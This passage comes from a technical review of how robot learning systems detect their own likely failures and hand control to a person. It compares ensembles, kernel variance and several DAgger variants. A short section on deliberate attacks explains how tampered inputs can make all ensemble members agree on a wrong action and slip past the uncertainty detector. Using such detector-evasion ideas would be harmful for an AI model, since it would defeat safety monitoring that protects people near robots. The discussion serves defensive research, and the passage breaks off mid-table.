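| Planning rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Most optimistic member | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of members | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
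| Most pessimistic member | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Both the average and the pessimistic rule clearly improved on the single model, but neither was consistently better. One reason may be that an average of log-probabilities also falls sharply when a single member assigns a path a near-zero probability. Neither rule helps if all the members assign a high probability to the same bad path. The pessimistic rule still failed in 58% of the roundabout runs.

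For such cases, Filos and colleagues added an alarm based on how much the ensemble members' ratings of the chosen path vary. They collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the scores from four seconds before each crash. The variance was a useful warning, but the single model's rating was not. When the variance passes a threshold, the car asks the driver to take over and learns from what the driver does. Success on the hardest layouts rose with the number of these demonstrations. However, learning during use can make a network forget earlier skills.

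### Handing control to a person

Every handover takes time, since the person has to interrupt other work, reach the controls and understand the scene. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

$$B = L\,C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control in either direction, $L$ is the time each switch takes, and $D$ is the time the person spends acting. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is $20L + 20$. If the person takes over twice for ten actions each, it is only $4L + 20$.

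A single threshold tends to produce many short takeovers, because control switches each time the score crosses it. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds. The robot requests help when a network predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than the higher threshold. While the person acts, the software can measure the actual difference, and the robot takes back control only when that difference falls below the lower threshold.

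Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger, which uses a single threshold, on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. In ten trials each, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times with 21 switches and 43 actions by the person, while SafeDAgger succeeded twice with 53 switches and 34 actions. LazyDAgger therefore places less burden on the person if a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help although its action differed greatly from what the person would have done.

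ThriftyDAgger, which the same group published later that year, keeps the stricter condition for returning control but changes when the robot asks for help. It combines the variance of an ensemble's actions with an estimate of the risk of failure, because a familiar bottleneck can be difficult even when the members agree. A network $Q$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal:

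$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a)$$

Hoque and colleagues train $Q$ on data from both the person and the robot. Its target is 1 in a state where the task is complete. In any other state, the target is its estimate for the next state multiplied by a discount $\gamma$, a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot certain to succeed in 50 steps would have a risk of 0.39, so $\gamma$ must be very close to 1 for the risk to reflect the chance of failure more than the distance to the goal. The software must also recognise when the task is complete.

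The robot requests help if either its novelty score or its risk score is above that score's threshold. The risk score therefore affects this decision only in familiar states, the only states where Hoque and colleagues trust it. The person gives control back when the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk is below a stricter threshold.

To set these thresholds, the person chooses a budget, such as requesting help in 1% of time steps. With that budget and 10,000 visited states, each threshold for requesting help is the value exceeded in only 100 of them. Control returns to the robot only when the risk is below its median and the difference between the two actions is below its average. Because the budget controls how often the robot asks rather than how dangerous a state must be, a policy that hardly ever fails would still request help at about the chosen rate during training,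 and one that fails constantly might request too little.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on placing a ring over a peg, with a budget for requests of 1% of steps. Disagreement triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, nearly twice the budget in total. The table shows how the trained policies performed alone and with a person available, and how many actions the person contributed per successful training run. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and decides when to take over.

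| Method | Successes alone | Successes with help | Person's actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without disagreement | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
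| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but its training included about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. More data doesn't explain all of it, since the version without disagreement also used many human actions and did much worse. Disagreement mattered more than risk for getting help at the right time. Removing disagreement reduced successes with help from 20 to 12, while removing the risk estimate reduced them only to 18. The 20 successes required a lot of help, with the person carrying out about a fifth of the actions.

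A real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. Working alone, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with ThriftyDAgger's policy, 10 with HG-DAgger's, and none with a policy trained only on demonstrations. With help, it succeeded in all 15 trials with either ThriftyDAgger or HG-DAgger.

### What later work changed

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that ThriftyDAgger depends on the accuracy of both of its estimates. A later paper, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), questions whether uncertainty is the right trigger. It reports that in simulated driving, uncertainty did not match the moments when a person would step in, such as when the car ahead suddenly turned. It also criticises fixed thresholds because the policy keeps changing as it learns. It instead proposes a rule trained to imitate people's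 decisions to intervene.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses task progress instead of the policy's uncertainty to decide when the robot should request help. A large pretrained model estimates from the camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot requests help if progress drops sharply over a short period or fails to rise over a longer one. Because this rule does not use the policy's outputs, engineers don't have to recalibrate it when the policy changes.

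On each of four simulated tasks, this detector reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, higher than any competitor, including ThriftyDAgger's detector and logpZO. Li and colleagues also used the same settings on four real tasks. However, a drop in progress often means that something has already gone wrong, such as the bowl slipping. logpZO remained competitive when Li and colleagues tuned the detectors for early alarms.

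Uncertainty still seems useful for deciding when a VLA should ask an expert. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), average success was 6.5 percentage points lower when the policy asked at random than when it asked the same number of times based on a trained network's uncertainty predictions. That network also did better than the entropy of the policy's actions. The helper can also be another AI model, as in *FastHarness* (2026), where the software adjusts how often the model supervises the policy based on how earlier attempts at the same stage of the task went.

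### Warning time and false alarms

An alarm has to come early enough for the person to take over and correct the problem. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in the four seconds that Filos and colleagues used for their warning test. A bowl that slips from 30 centimetres above the table lands in a quarter of a second, but the bowl-placing arm computed a new score only once per second. No one could catch the bowl if the alarm came after it slipped, so a useful alarm has to come before the arm lifts it.

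LazyDAgger avoids the time limit by assuming that the robot can pause until the person arrives. This is often realistic for an arm above a table, but a car or drone also needs an automatic fallback that keeps it safe until the person takes over.

A robot can wait a long time for help when one person supervises several. In the ThriftyDAgger experiments, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring-and-peg task, and played a card-matching game between requests for help. When using HG-DAgger, they watched the robots constantly and didn't play. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

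| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

SafeDAgger interrupted the participants most often, and both the robots and the people got the least done with it. Participants also reported more frustration and mental effort with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed almost twice as many tasks as when participants watched them constantly, which suggests that a good alarm can be better than continuous supervision of several robots. The study was small, and the robots were simulated, so their failures could not hurt anyone.

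False alarms can remove most of this benefit. In the earlier example, a robot that failed in 5% of 1,000 runs caused 378 alarms, of which about 46 were real. If an operator needs 40 seconds to respond to each alarm, responding to all of them takes 4.2 hours, or about five and a half minutes per real alarm. If each run lasts 20 seconds, watching all 1,000 would take 5.6 hours, so the alarm saves only about a quarter of the operator's time.

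### Asking for more demonstrations

Engineers can also use disagreement to choose new training data, which reduces future failures but doesn't help the robot in its current run. SAVE, the procedure by Römer and colleagues for choosing demonstrations, computes the ensemble's velocity-field disagreement for many possible opening scenes of each task. Always picking the highest score could use up the budget on a few strange scenes. SAVE therefore first averages the disagreement over each task's scenes and draws task $k$ with probability

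$$w_k = \frac{U_k^{\tau}}{\sum_j U_j^{\tau}}$$

where $U_k$ is the task's average disagreement and $\tau$ controls how strongly SAVE favours uncertain tasks. If three tasks have averages of 1, 2 and 3 and $\tau$ is 2, their probabilities are 7%, 29% and 64%. Within the chosen task, a person then demonstrates the scene with the highest disagreement. After each batch, all ensemble members train on a mixture of old and new demonstrations so that they don't forget earlier tasks.

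After 150 demonstrations on three real tasks, SAVE averaged 47% success and the best competing method averaged 39%, with partial credit for completed steps. In simulation, SAVE's lead over the best alternative was smaller, between 1.9 and 5.1 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right tasks. For SmolVLA, SAVE's choice of tasks raised success by 11.1 points over choosing tasks at random, while choosing the most uncertain scene within a task added 3.4 points over a random scene.

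SAVE's demonstrations start from the opening scene, so they may not include recoveries. Corrections recorded during a takeover include recoveries and take less time to collect. In the rice-scooping task, Moletta and colleagues trained one policy on 60 full demonstrations, totaling 869 seconds, and another on a mix of 20 full demonstrations and 40 corrections, totaling 466 seconds. The first policy moved an average of 41 grams of rice per trial, and the second moved 49 grams.

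## How well ensembles and single-policy detectors find trouble, and what both miss

Ensembles did well in early tests of detectors for unfamiliar situations, which used small simulated games and policies that had learned by trial and error. *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) trained a policy to land a simulated rocket on a pad in the upper left of the screen, then moved the pad toward the lower right in five steps. The ensemble produced ten value estimates from shared hidden layers and flagged a state as unfamiliar if their variance was more than one standard deviation above the average variance in training.

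The flags became more accurate as the pad moved farther. The best ensemble, which used the fixed random functions of Osband and colleagues, reached an F1 score of 0.903 at the largest shift. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. A dropout-based detector gave erratic results with no clear relation to how far the pad had moved.

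*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) found that ensembles did best on two of three games. In one, the policy balanced a pole on a cart, and the researchers made the pole four times as long. The best of five ensemble trials had an AUROC of 0.993, but the average was 0.883, barely above the 0.880 of a single network with randomly chosen weights switched off. On a pendulum, the ensemble reached at most 0.619, while dropout reached 0.727.

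The benchmark tested these detectors only on altered games in which the policy failed, so it doesn't measure how often an ensemble would stop a robot that was handling an unfamiliar situation well.

### The 2026 re-test

In October 2026, Keller and colleagues tested whether a second policy is needed. They compared ensemble scores from two policies with kernel variance, which uses a single policy's embeddings to measure how well the demonstrations cover a scene. One version of kernel variance, the context head, uses embeddings from the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text. The other, the action head, uses embeddings from the part that generates motion.

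Keller and colleagues modeled their experiment on the one in which Römer and colleagues first tested velocity-field disagreement (VFD) on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. They again used three random seeds and policies first trained on 30 other tasks and three of the ten. They compared the scores before the first round of extra demonstrations and after the tenth, running the policy three times from each of 50 opening scenes per task.

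In the table, "Ranking of tasks" shows how well each score ranked the ten tasks by success, where 1 means that success always fell as the score rose. "Ranking within a task" gives each score's AUROC for ranking opening scenes of the same task by their failure rate after ten rounds. GU is generative uncertainty, the ensemble score computed by giving both policies the same starting noise.

| Score | Policies needed | Ranking of tasks | Ranking within a task |
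|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Kernel variance, context head | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Kernel variance, action head | 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Number of demonstrations | – | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Both kernel heads ranked the tasks about as well as VFD did. The context head's lead of 0.02 is well within the experiment's uncertainty (the 95% interval for the difference is −0.02 to 0.09).

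### What counting demonstrations reveals about the benchmark

The last row of the table ranks tasks only by how many demonstrations of each were in the training data. This ranking uses no information about the scene or the policy, but it did at least as well as every uncertainty score.

The reason is clearest before the first round, when the policy had demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70–88% of its runs on those three and almost never on the other seven. The count reached 0.94 then, and any score that separated the three familiar tasks from the rest was bound to do well too. Across nine scores, those that tracked the count more closely also tracked success more closely. These two degrees of closeness had a correlation above 0.99 before the first round and of 0.94 after the tenth.

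Recognising poorly covered tasks is still useful. A robot given a new instruction in a new kitchen has no demonstration counts to consult, and both VFD and kernel variance can estimate coverage from the observation alone. But a high correlation across tasks doesn't show that a score can identify which runs will fail within a task the robot knows. This caution also applies to VFD's original result, because Römer and colleagues used the same test.

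All the scores did poorly at that second job. The best within-task AUROC was 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5, and the 95% intervals for GU and the context head both reached down to 0.5. Much of this is due to the benchmark. After ten rounds, about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between runs from the same opening scene. If the arm succeeds in half of its attempts from one scene, no score computed from that scene can predict which attempts will succeed. Only 20–25% of the variation came from lasting differences between scenes of the same task.

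Keller and colleagues also compared how the context head and VFD ranked scenes. The rankings were similar over all tasks together, with a correlation of 0.59 after ten rounds, but within tasks the correlation was only about 0.26. The two methods therefore rated different scenes as risky, and the outcomes varied too much to show which was right.

### Choosing demonstrations and choosing when to get help

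The researchers next used the scores in SAVE, the procedure that requests demonstrations where a score is high. They replaced VFD with other scores and made 75 requests in each run.

| Basis for requests | Final success | New demonstrations out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.7% | 46 |
| VFD | 61.9% | 69 |
| GU | 64.4% | 63 |
| Context head | 65.7% | 75 |
| Action head | 61.8% | 75 |

Every score beat random choice, but three seeds are too few to rank the scores against each other. VFD reached 67.1% in the original study, and Keller and colleagues suggest that differences between training runs may explain the gap. The procedure can request a demonstration that is already in the training data. With random choice, 29 of the 75 requests were repeats of this kind, so some of the scores' advantage may come from avoiding them. The kernel heads produced no repeat requests, because their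 score drops to its minimum for any scene that enters the training data.

For the second decision, the software handed the most uncertain opening scenes to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. This policy had trained on all 40 tasks and succeeded in about 80% of its runs. If $A(q)$ is the overall success rate when the software hands over a share $q$ of the scenes, the measure of a score's value is

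$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big[A(q) - A_{\text{random}}(q)\big]\,dq}{\int_0^1 \big[A_{\text{best}}(q) - A_{\text{random}}(q)\big]\,dq}$$

It is 0 for handing over scenes at random and 1 for the best possible order in hindsight.

A score can detect failures and still do badly on this measure. Suppose the robot's policy succeeds in scenes 1 and 2 and fails in scenes 3 and 4, while the stronger policy fails only in scene 4. If the software can hand over one scene to the stronger policy, choosing scene 3 raises overall success from 50% to 75%. Choosing scene 4 leaves it at 50%, even though scene 4 may be the most unfamiliar. A random choice would do better, with an expected success rate of 56%.

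Across all tasks, VFD scored 0.48, the context head 0.50 and the action head 0.51. The demonstration count again matched them, with 0.52. Within tasks, the action head scored highest of these, with 0.11. Keller and colleagues also ranked scenes by how much the stronger policy had gained in a single earlier run. This ranking scored 0.27, so even direct evidence about a scene was of limited help.

### Changing one thing at a time

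Because LIBERO's standard scenes differ so little, Keller and colleagues altered the opening scenes in 17 ways and measured how well each score distinguished the altered scenes from the originals. They used new policies trained on all ten tasks, so that a score could no longer do well by detecting which tasks had no demonstrations. The table shows the AUROC for some of the changes.

| Change | VFD | Context head | Action head |
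|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera image black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Names of objects replaced by synonyms | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Light reduced to 40% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Target object 75% hidden from the table camera | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Target object rotated by 90° | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
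| Average of all 17 changes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The action head did clearly better than VFD on 12 of the 17 changes and clearly worse on none, although Keller and colleagues treat these individual comparisons as exploratory. They also chose their head designs through informal trials, keeping the versions that worked well.

All three scores barely detected the wrong gripper position, but the head that reads only the arm's measured state always detected it. An error of 3 cm could make a gripper close beside the rim of a bowl instead of on it, even though the camera images look normal. An engineer who relies on one score for the whole policy could add a separate check for each sensor, but each check would be another source of false alarms.

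In another test, the researchers introduced 12 kinds of change while the arm was moving and examined the next 50 time steps. The average AUROC was 0.76 for VFD, 0.80 for the context head and 0.79 for the action head. The scores detected the removal of the target object well, with an AUROC of about 0.9. They barely detected a 2 cm shift and 3° turn of the table camera (0.54 to 0.58), although small camera movements are among the more likely accidents around a real robot.

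This test used only two starting scenes per task and measured whether the scores rose after a change. It did not measure whether an alarm would have come before a failure, or how often alarms would have gone off in ordinary runs.

### Easily detected and harmful are different

Changes that were easier to detect tended to do more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.75–0.79 between detectability and harm for VFD and the kernel heads. There were large exceptions, however. Some easily detected changes did little harm, and the action head detected some rearranged scenes only moderately well even though they lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points.

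Keller and colleagues then repeated the handover test with altered scenes. The stronger policy had trained on the same demonstrations as the robot's policy, but with half of the examples altered in similar ways. The table shows both policies' success rates.

| Scene | Robot's policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 79% |
| Names of objects replaced by synonyms | 27% | 68% |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 13% | 58% |
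| Wrist camera image black | 0% | 50% |
| Average of the 12 changes used | 58% | 71% |

Handing over the most uncertain scenes now worked much better than on the standard scenes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the action head reached 0.46 within tasks, and VFD and the context head each reached 0.40. The scores also predicted failure better. Their within-task AUROC rose from at most 0.61 to 0.79 for the action head, 0.76 for the context head and 0.75 for VFD. The results on the standard scenes were therefore weak at least partly because those scenes were too alike.

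The conditions favoured the detectors because the stronger policy had been trained on the same changes that made the scenes unfamiliar. Handing over control did not help, or made things worse, where the stronger policy had no advantage. Moving the camera reduced both policies' performance about equally, and when the target object was partly hidden, the stronger policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the robot's own. A person who takes over may also do no better than the robot if, for example, both have the same blocked view.

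### Why novelty scores win some tests and lose others

Kernel variance, a novelty score, matched or beat VFD in all these tests. But in Römer and colleagues' earlier comparison of failure detection, VFD beat two other novelty scores, logpZO and RND-OE, by at least 8 percentage points. Both results can hold because the tests required different things.

In the ranking of tasks, the unfamiliar tasks were the ones the policy failed, so measuring familiarity alone was enough. In the failure tests on LIBERO-Plus and the real arm, the researchers altered every scene, so even the successful runs, about half of the total, were unfamiliar. A detector therefore had to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. VFD has an advantage there because two policies can agree on the right action in a scene that looks new.

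A detector's measured accuracy also depends on its alarm threshold. Suppose a novelty score is at most 1 in ordinary successful runs, between 2 and 3 in successful runs with altered scenes, and between 4 and 5 in failed runs with altered scenes. Among the altered runs, every failure scores higher than every success, so the AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 1, set from ordinary runs, raises an alarm in every altered run, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5. Römer and colleagues used thresholds from ordinary runs, whereas Keller and colleagues mostly measured rankings, which can stay perfect even when the score rises in every altered run.

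The estimators also take their input from different layers of the network. Römer and colleagues gave logpZO and RND-OE activations from a middle layer of SmolVLA's vision-language model. The kernel heads use later layers, where differences that don't affect the action may have partly disappeared. Keller and colleagues did not compare their heads with logpZO or RND, so we don't know how much of the heads' success comes from the kernel method itself.

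Results from other researchers fit this explanation. Lee and Har measured how well random network distillation (RND) predicted failures of the VLA π0.5 in 12 groups of altered simulated tasks. Its AUROC was 0.97 in one group and 0.54 in another, and averaged 0.74. Their own score, the variance between slightly altered copies of the policy, averaged 0.87. But RND did best on a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and now had to do it with a black cup. Its AUROC over 50 runs was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the altered copies. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may predict failure better when a robot has only one task and a fairly constant workspace.

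Detection is harder when a robot receives entirely new tasks. Park and colleagues tested detectors on tasks that were in the detectors' training data and on tasks that were not. With the VLA OpenVLA in simulation, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.67 on seen tasks to 0.51 on unseen ones, and that of logpZO fell from 0.66 to 0.55. However, logpZO's balanced accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with π0.5 on another benchmark.

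Park and colleagues trained their detector on runs labelled as successes or failures. With OpenVLA, it reached 0.85 on the known tasks and 0.83 on the new ones. They also gave the novelty estimators embeddings from failed runs, so access to failures alone doesn't explain the difference. Learning what failure looks like seems to transfer better to new tasks than learning what is familiar, but the robot must first fail many times. Park and colleagues did not test an ensemble of separately trained policies.

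### Agreement on a wrong answer

An ensemble can miss a failure because all its members make the same mistake. If $a^*$ is the correct action, $a_m$ the action of member $m$ and $\bar a$ the average over $M$ members, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_m - a^*)^2 = (\bar a - a^*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_m - \bar a)^2$$

The left-hand side is the members' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which software can compute while the robot runs. The term before it is the error that the members share, which the detector can't compute because doing so requires the correct action.

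The two small policies from the plate-and-mat example show how much can stay hidden. The plate is at 0.9, the mat is at 0.5, and the gripper should go to 0.9.

| Training | Outputs | Shared error, squared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 0.78 and 0.58 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| With weight decay | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.040 | 0 |

Both ensembles send the gripper about 0.2 away from the plate on average. The first one gives a warning and the second does not.

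Ensemble members share errors because they are built and trained in similar ways. They learn from the same demonstrations, so a habit of the demonstrators, such as always leaving the plate on the mat, causes the same errors in all of them. They usually have the same architecture, which makes them likely to extrapolate in similar ways. Large policies often start from the same pretrained network too, so they all inherit any gaps in its training data.

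Keller and colleagues, citing three earlier studies, say that ensemble members often converge to similar functions in practice. Römer and colleagues found that adding members barely changed VFD's ranking of tasks, but this doesn't rule out convergence, since the extra members may have had the same blind spots.

Image recognition provides a more direct test. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) trained classifiers on five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested whether they could recognise pictures from the other five as new. An ordinary ensemble had an AUROC of 0.80. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new pictures, it accepted only 39% of the familiar ones as familiar. When the new pictures came from a different collection, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97. Ensembles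 were therefore worst at detecting new pictures that closely resembled the training data.

Țifrea and colleagues attribute such misses to too little disagreement between ensemble members. They retrained each member to give one arbitrary label, different for each member, to a whole batch of unlabelled pictures, some familiar and some new. They stopped training before the members learned the wrong labels for the familiar pictures. The members then disagreed mainly on the new ones, and the AUROC rose to 0.89. The method needs examples of the new categories, though nobody has to label them. For a robot, this would mean recording unfamiliar situations before the detector could recognise them, much as Danesh and colleagues simulated altered physics in advance.

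Robot policies show signs of the same problem, as in the familiar Push-T scenes where VFD missed most failures. In one test, Keller and colleagues inserted "do not" into the instruction during a run. VFD distinguished the negated instruction from the original with an AUROC of only 0.63, compared with 0.90 for a strong rewording that kept the meaning. Both policies may have carried on with the task despite the negation. The context head reached 0.83, since the negated sentence was new regardless of how the policies responded.

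An ensemble can still be useful when its members share weights. Sedlmeier and colleagues used value estimates that differed only in the last layer, and these still detected the moved landing pad. Lee and Har used altered copies of a single trained policy. In one of their examples, the plate had moved since training, but the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be. The copies' disagreement passed the alarm threshold before the robot put the bowl down.

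Single-policy detectors don't depend on ensemble members making different mistakes, but they can also miss failures in familiar scenes. A low kernel variance means that the demonstrations include similar scenes, but as Keller and colleagues point out, the policy may not have learned to act well in them. If a robot fumbles a grasp it has seen a hundred times, both kinds of detector may fail to raise an alarm.

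### Deliberate attacks

The changes described so far were real or simulated accidents, but someone may also deliberately alter what a robot sees to make its policy commit a particular mistake. Research on image recognition has long shown that neural networks are vulnerable to such adversarial inputs, which can look almost normal to a person. It has also shown that an input crafted to fool one network often fools others trained for the same task, even if the attacker has never had access to them. So although an ensemble is harder to fool than a single policy, its members don't fail independently.

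The plate-and-mat policies illustrate both outcomes. Suppose the plate and mat are really at 0.5, and an attacker tampers with the positions that the policies receive. If the attacker changes only the plate's position to 0.9, the first policy's output moves by 0.28 and the second's by only 0.08, so their disagreement rises. If the attacker changes both positions to 0.9, both outputs move to 0.9 and the policies agree. A novelty estimator would also miss this second attack if the demonstrations included scenes with the plate and mat at 0.9. Only another source of information, such as a second camera, could then expose the false scene.

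Published evidence on uncertainty scores under attack comes mainly from image classifiers. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Gal, in which the epistemic uncertainty of a network with dropout rose on adversarial images. They regard such images as a kind of out-of-distribution data because the images lie far from the training images. This suggests that uncertainty scores could help detect attacks aimed only at changing the network's answer. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that produces the wrong action while keeping the score low.

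The robot experiments described here don't show how their detectors would cope with such an attacker. Keller and colleagues tested 20 kinds of change, including random image noise so strong that VFD detected it with an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that responds well to random noise may still miss a much smaller change designed to avoid it. Ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained network may be especially vulnerable, because an input that misleads the image processing they inherited could mislead them all.

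## What the detectors cost in training, memory and reaction time

Kernel variance did about as well as a two-policy ensemble in most of Keller and colleagues' tests, so engineers may choose between them based on how much training, memory and computing time each needs. Early ensembles needed little of these. The networks in ThriftyDAgger took in 51 numbers and returned five. With two hidden layers of 256 units, such a network has about 80,000 weights, and five such networks fit in less than two megabytes. A VLA has hundreds of millions or billions of weights, and engineers have to train, store and run every extra member of the ensemble.

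### How each cost grows with the number of members

If one policy takes $T$ hours to train on a graphics processor (GPU), an ensemble of $M$ policies takes $MT$ GPU-hours. Retraining on new demonstrations also takes $M$ times as many GPU-hours as it would for one policy, because every member has to be retrained. If an engineer retrained only the policy that controls the robot, the members would disagree in exactly the scenes that the new demonstrations cover, because the others would not have learned from them.

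Memory grows in proportion to the number of ensemble members too. A weight usually takes two bytes when a policy runs, so storing $M$ members, each with $P$ weights, takes $2PM$ bytes.

| Policy | Weights | One policy | Two members | Four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 550 million | 1.1 GB | 2.2 GB | 4.4 GB |
| X-VLA | 900 million | 1.8 GB | 3.6 GB | 7.2 GB |
| π0.5 | 3.6 billion | 7.2 GB | 14.4 GB | 28.8 GB |
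| FastWAM | 6 billion | 12 GB | 24 GB | 48 GB |

Römer and colleagues ran their real robot arm with an RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Two copies of FastWAM would fit on it but four would not, and four copies of π0.5 would leave little room for intermediate results. Training a policy takes several times as much memory as running it, but engineers can train the ensemble's members one after another, so peak training memory does not grow with the size of the ensemble.

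Parallel hardware helps most with the third drawback, the delay before each decision. With a GPU for each member, all members can run at the same time, and the ensemble takes little longer than its slowest member. Training also finishes sooner, since the members don't depend on each other, but the total GPU-hours and memory stay the same. A mobile robot would also have to carry the extra GPUs and power them from its battery, or rely on a wireless connection.

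### The delay of velocity-field disagreement

Römer and colleagues measured how much time velocity-field disagreement (VFD) adds to each SmolVLA decision on a single GPU, and how well each setting detected failures in the 152 real-arm runs. "Moments" are the points during action generation when the software compares the policies, and "samples" are the noise samples it uses.

| Policies compared | Moments | Samples | Added time | Total time relative to one policy | Balanced accuracy |
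|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 4 | 8 | 251 ms | 2.48 × | 0.78 |
| Two members | 4 | 8 | 89 ms | 1.53 × | 0.73 |
| Two members | 1 | 8 | 49 ms | 1.29 × | 0.72 |
| Two members | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 1.19 × | 0.70 |
| One policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 1.17 × | 0.68 |

The policy alone takes about 170 ms. Processing the images, instruction and arm state takes about 25 ms, and the ten generation steps that follow, at about 14 ms each, bring the total to 165 ms. The table gives nearly the same figure, 168 ms, since 89 ms is 53% of the base time.

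The policy that controls the arm has to calculate its own velocities anyway, so VFD adds work only for the other members. Each of them processes the observation once and calculates one velocity per moment. With $k$ moments and eight samples, the added time in milliseconds is therefore roughly

$$(M-1)\,(25 + 14k)$$

This gives 81 ms for two members and 243 ms for four, both 8 ms below the measured times. The delay grows almost in proportion to the number of extra members because each has its own weights, and a single GPU gains little from running them together. Noise samples share the same weights, so the GPU can process them as a batch. Going from one sample to eight raised the added time only from 32 to 49 ms.

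The third and fourth members together add 162 ms and raise balanced accuracy by 0.05. With two members, comparing the policies at one moment instead of four saves 40 ms and lowers balanced accuracy by 0.01. With four members, Römer and colleagues found no loss from using a single late moment, $s = 0.8$, when little noise remains in the action chunk. At 49 ms per extra member, this would add about 150 ms instead of 251 ms. Reducing the number of moments is therefore a better first step than removing members when an engineer needs a faster score.

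These accuracy differences are uncertain because, with 67 failures and 85 successes, each balanced accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.035. Comparisons between settings are more reliable than that figure suggests because all settings used the same runs, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be chance.

### Why delay matters for safety

Römer and colleagues' arm made one decision per second, after every 15 actions. Each decision took 17% of that second with one policy, 26% with two members and the default setting, and 42% with four members, so all three were fast enough. If the arm replanned after every five actions, it would have 333 ms per decision. Two members would still be fast enough, since they take 259 ms, but four would be too slow at 421 ms.

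Even a delay that fits between decisions can do harm. Seligmann and colleagues warn that added delay can disturb the control loop and push the robot into states unlike its training data. Suppose a bowl is sliding across the table at 10 cm per second. By the time one policy has produced a chunk, the bowl has moved 1.7 cm from where the camera recorded it. With a four-member ensemble, it has moved 4.2 cm, and the gripper may close beside the rim. The next image then shows a missed grasp, which the demonstrations may not include.

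An arm that stops to wait for each decision avoids acting on old images, but its motion becomes jerky, unlike the motion in the demonstrations. The software can instead let the arm start a new chunk while the detector is still running. Two-member VFD would then delay no actions, but its alarm would come 89 ms late, after the arm had begun its second action. An arm moving at 20 cm per second travels 1.8 cm in that time, and 5 cm in the 251 ms that four members need.

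Computing time is often the smaller part of the reaction time. If something goes wrong just after the cameras have recorded the scene, the arm in this experiment receives its next images a second later. Computation then takes about 0.26 seconds with two members and 0.42 with four, so replanning twice as often would save more time than removing two members. On the real arm, VFD's alarms came on average at about half the length of the longest run, which is at least several seconds after the start. For most of these failures, a score that rose earlier would have helped more than one that took 100 ms less to compute.

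### Fifteen GPU-hours or fifteen GPU-minutes

Keller and colleagues measured the compute required for a second policy and for kernel variance as SmolVLA learned from new demonstrations over 15 rounds. The table gives GPU-minutes for two ensemble scores and the two kernel heads, excluding time spent training the policy that controls the robot.

| Score | Extra time per round | Scoring 500 opening scenes |
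|---|---|---|
| VFD, two policies | 43.8 | 38.8 |
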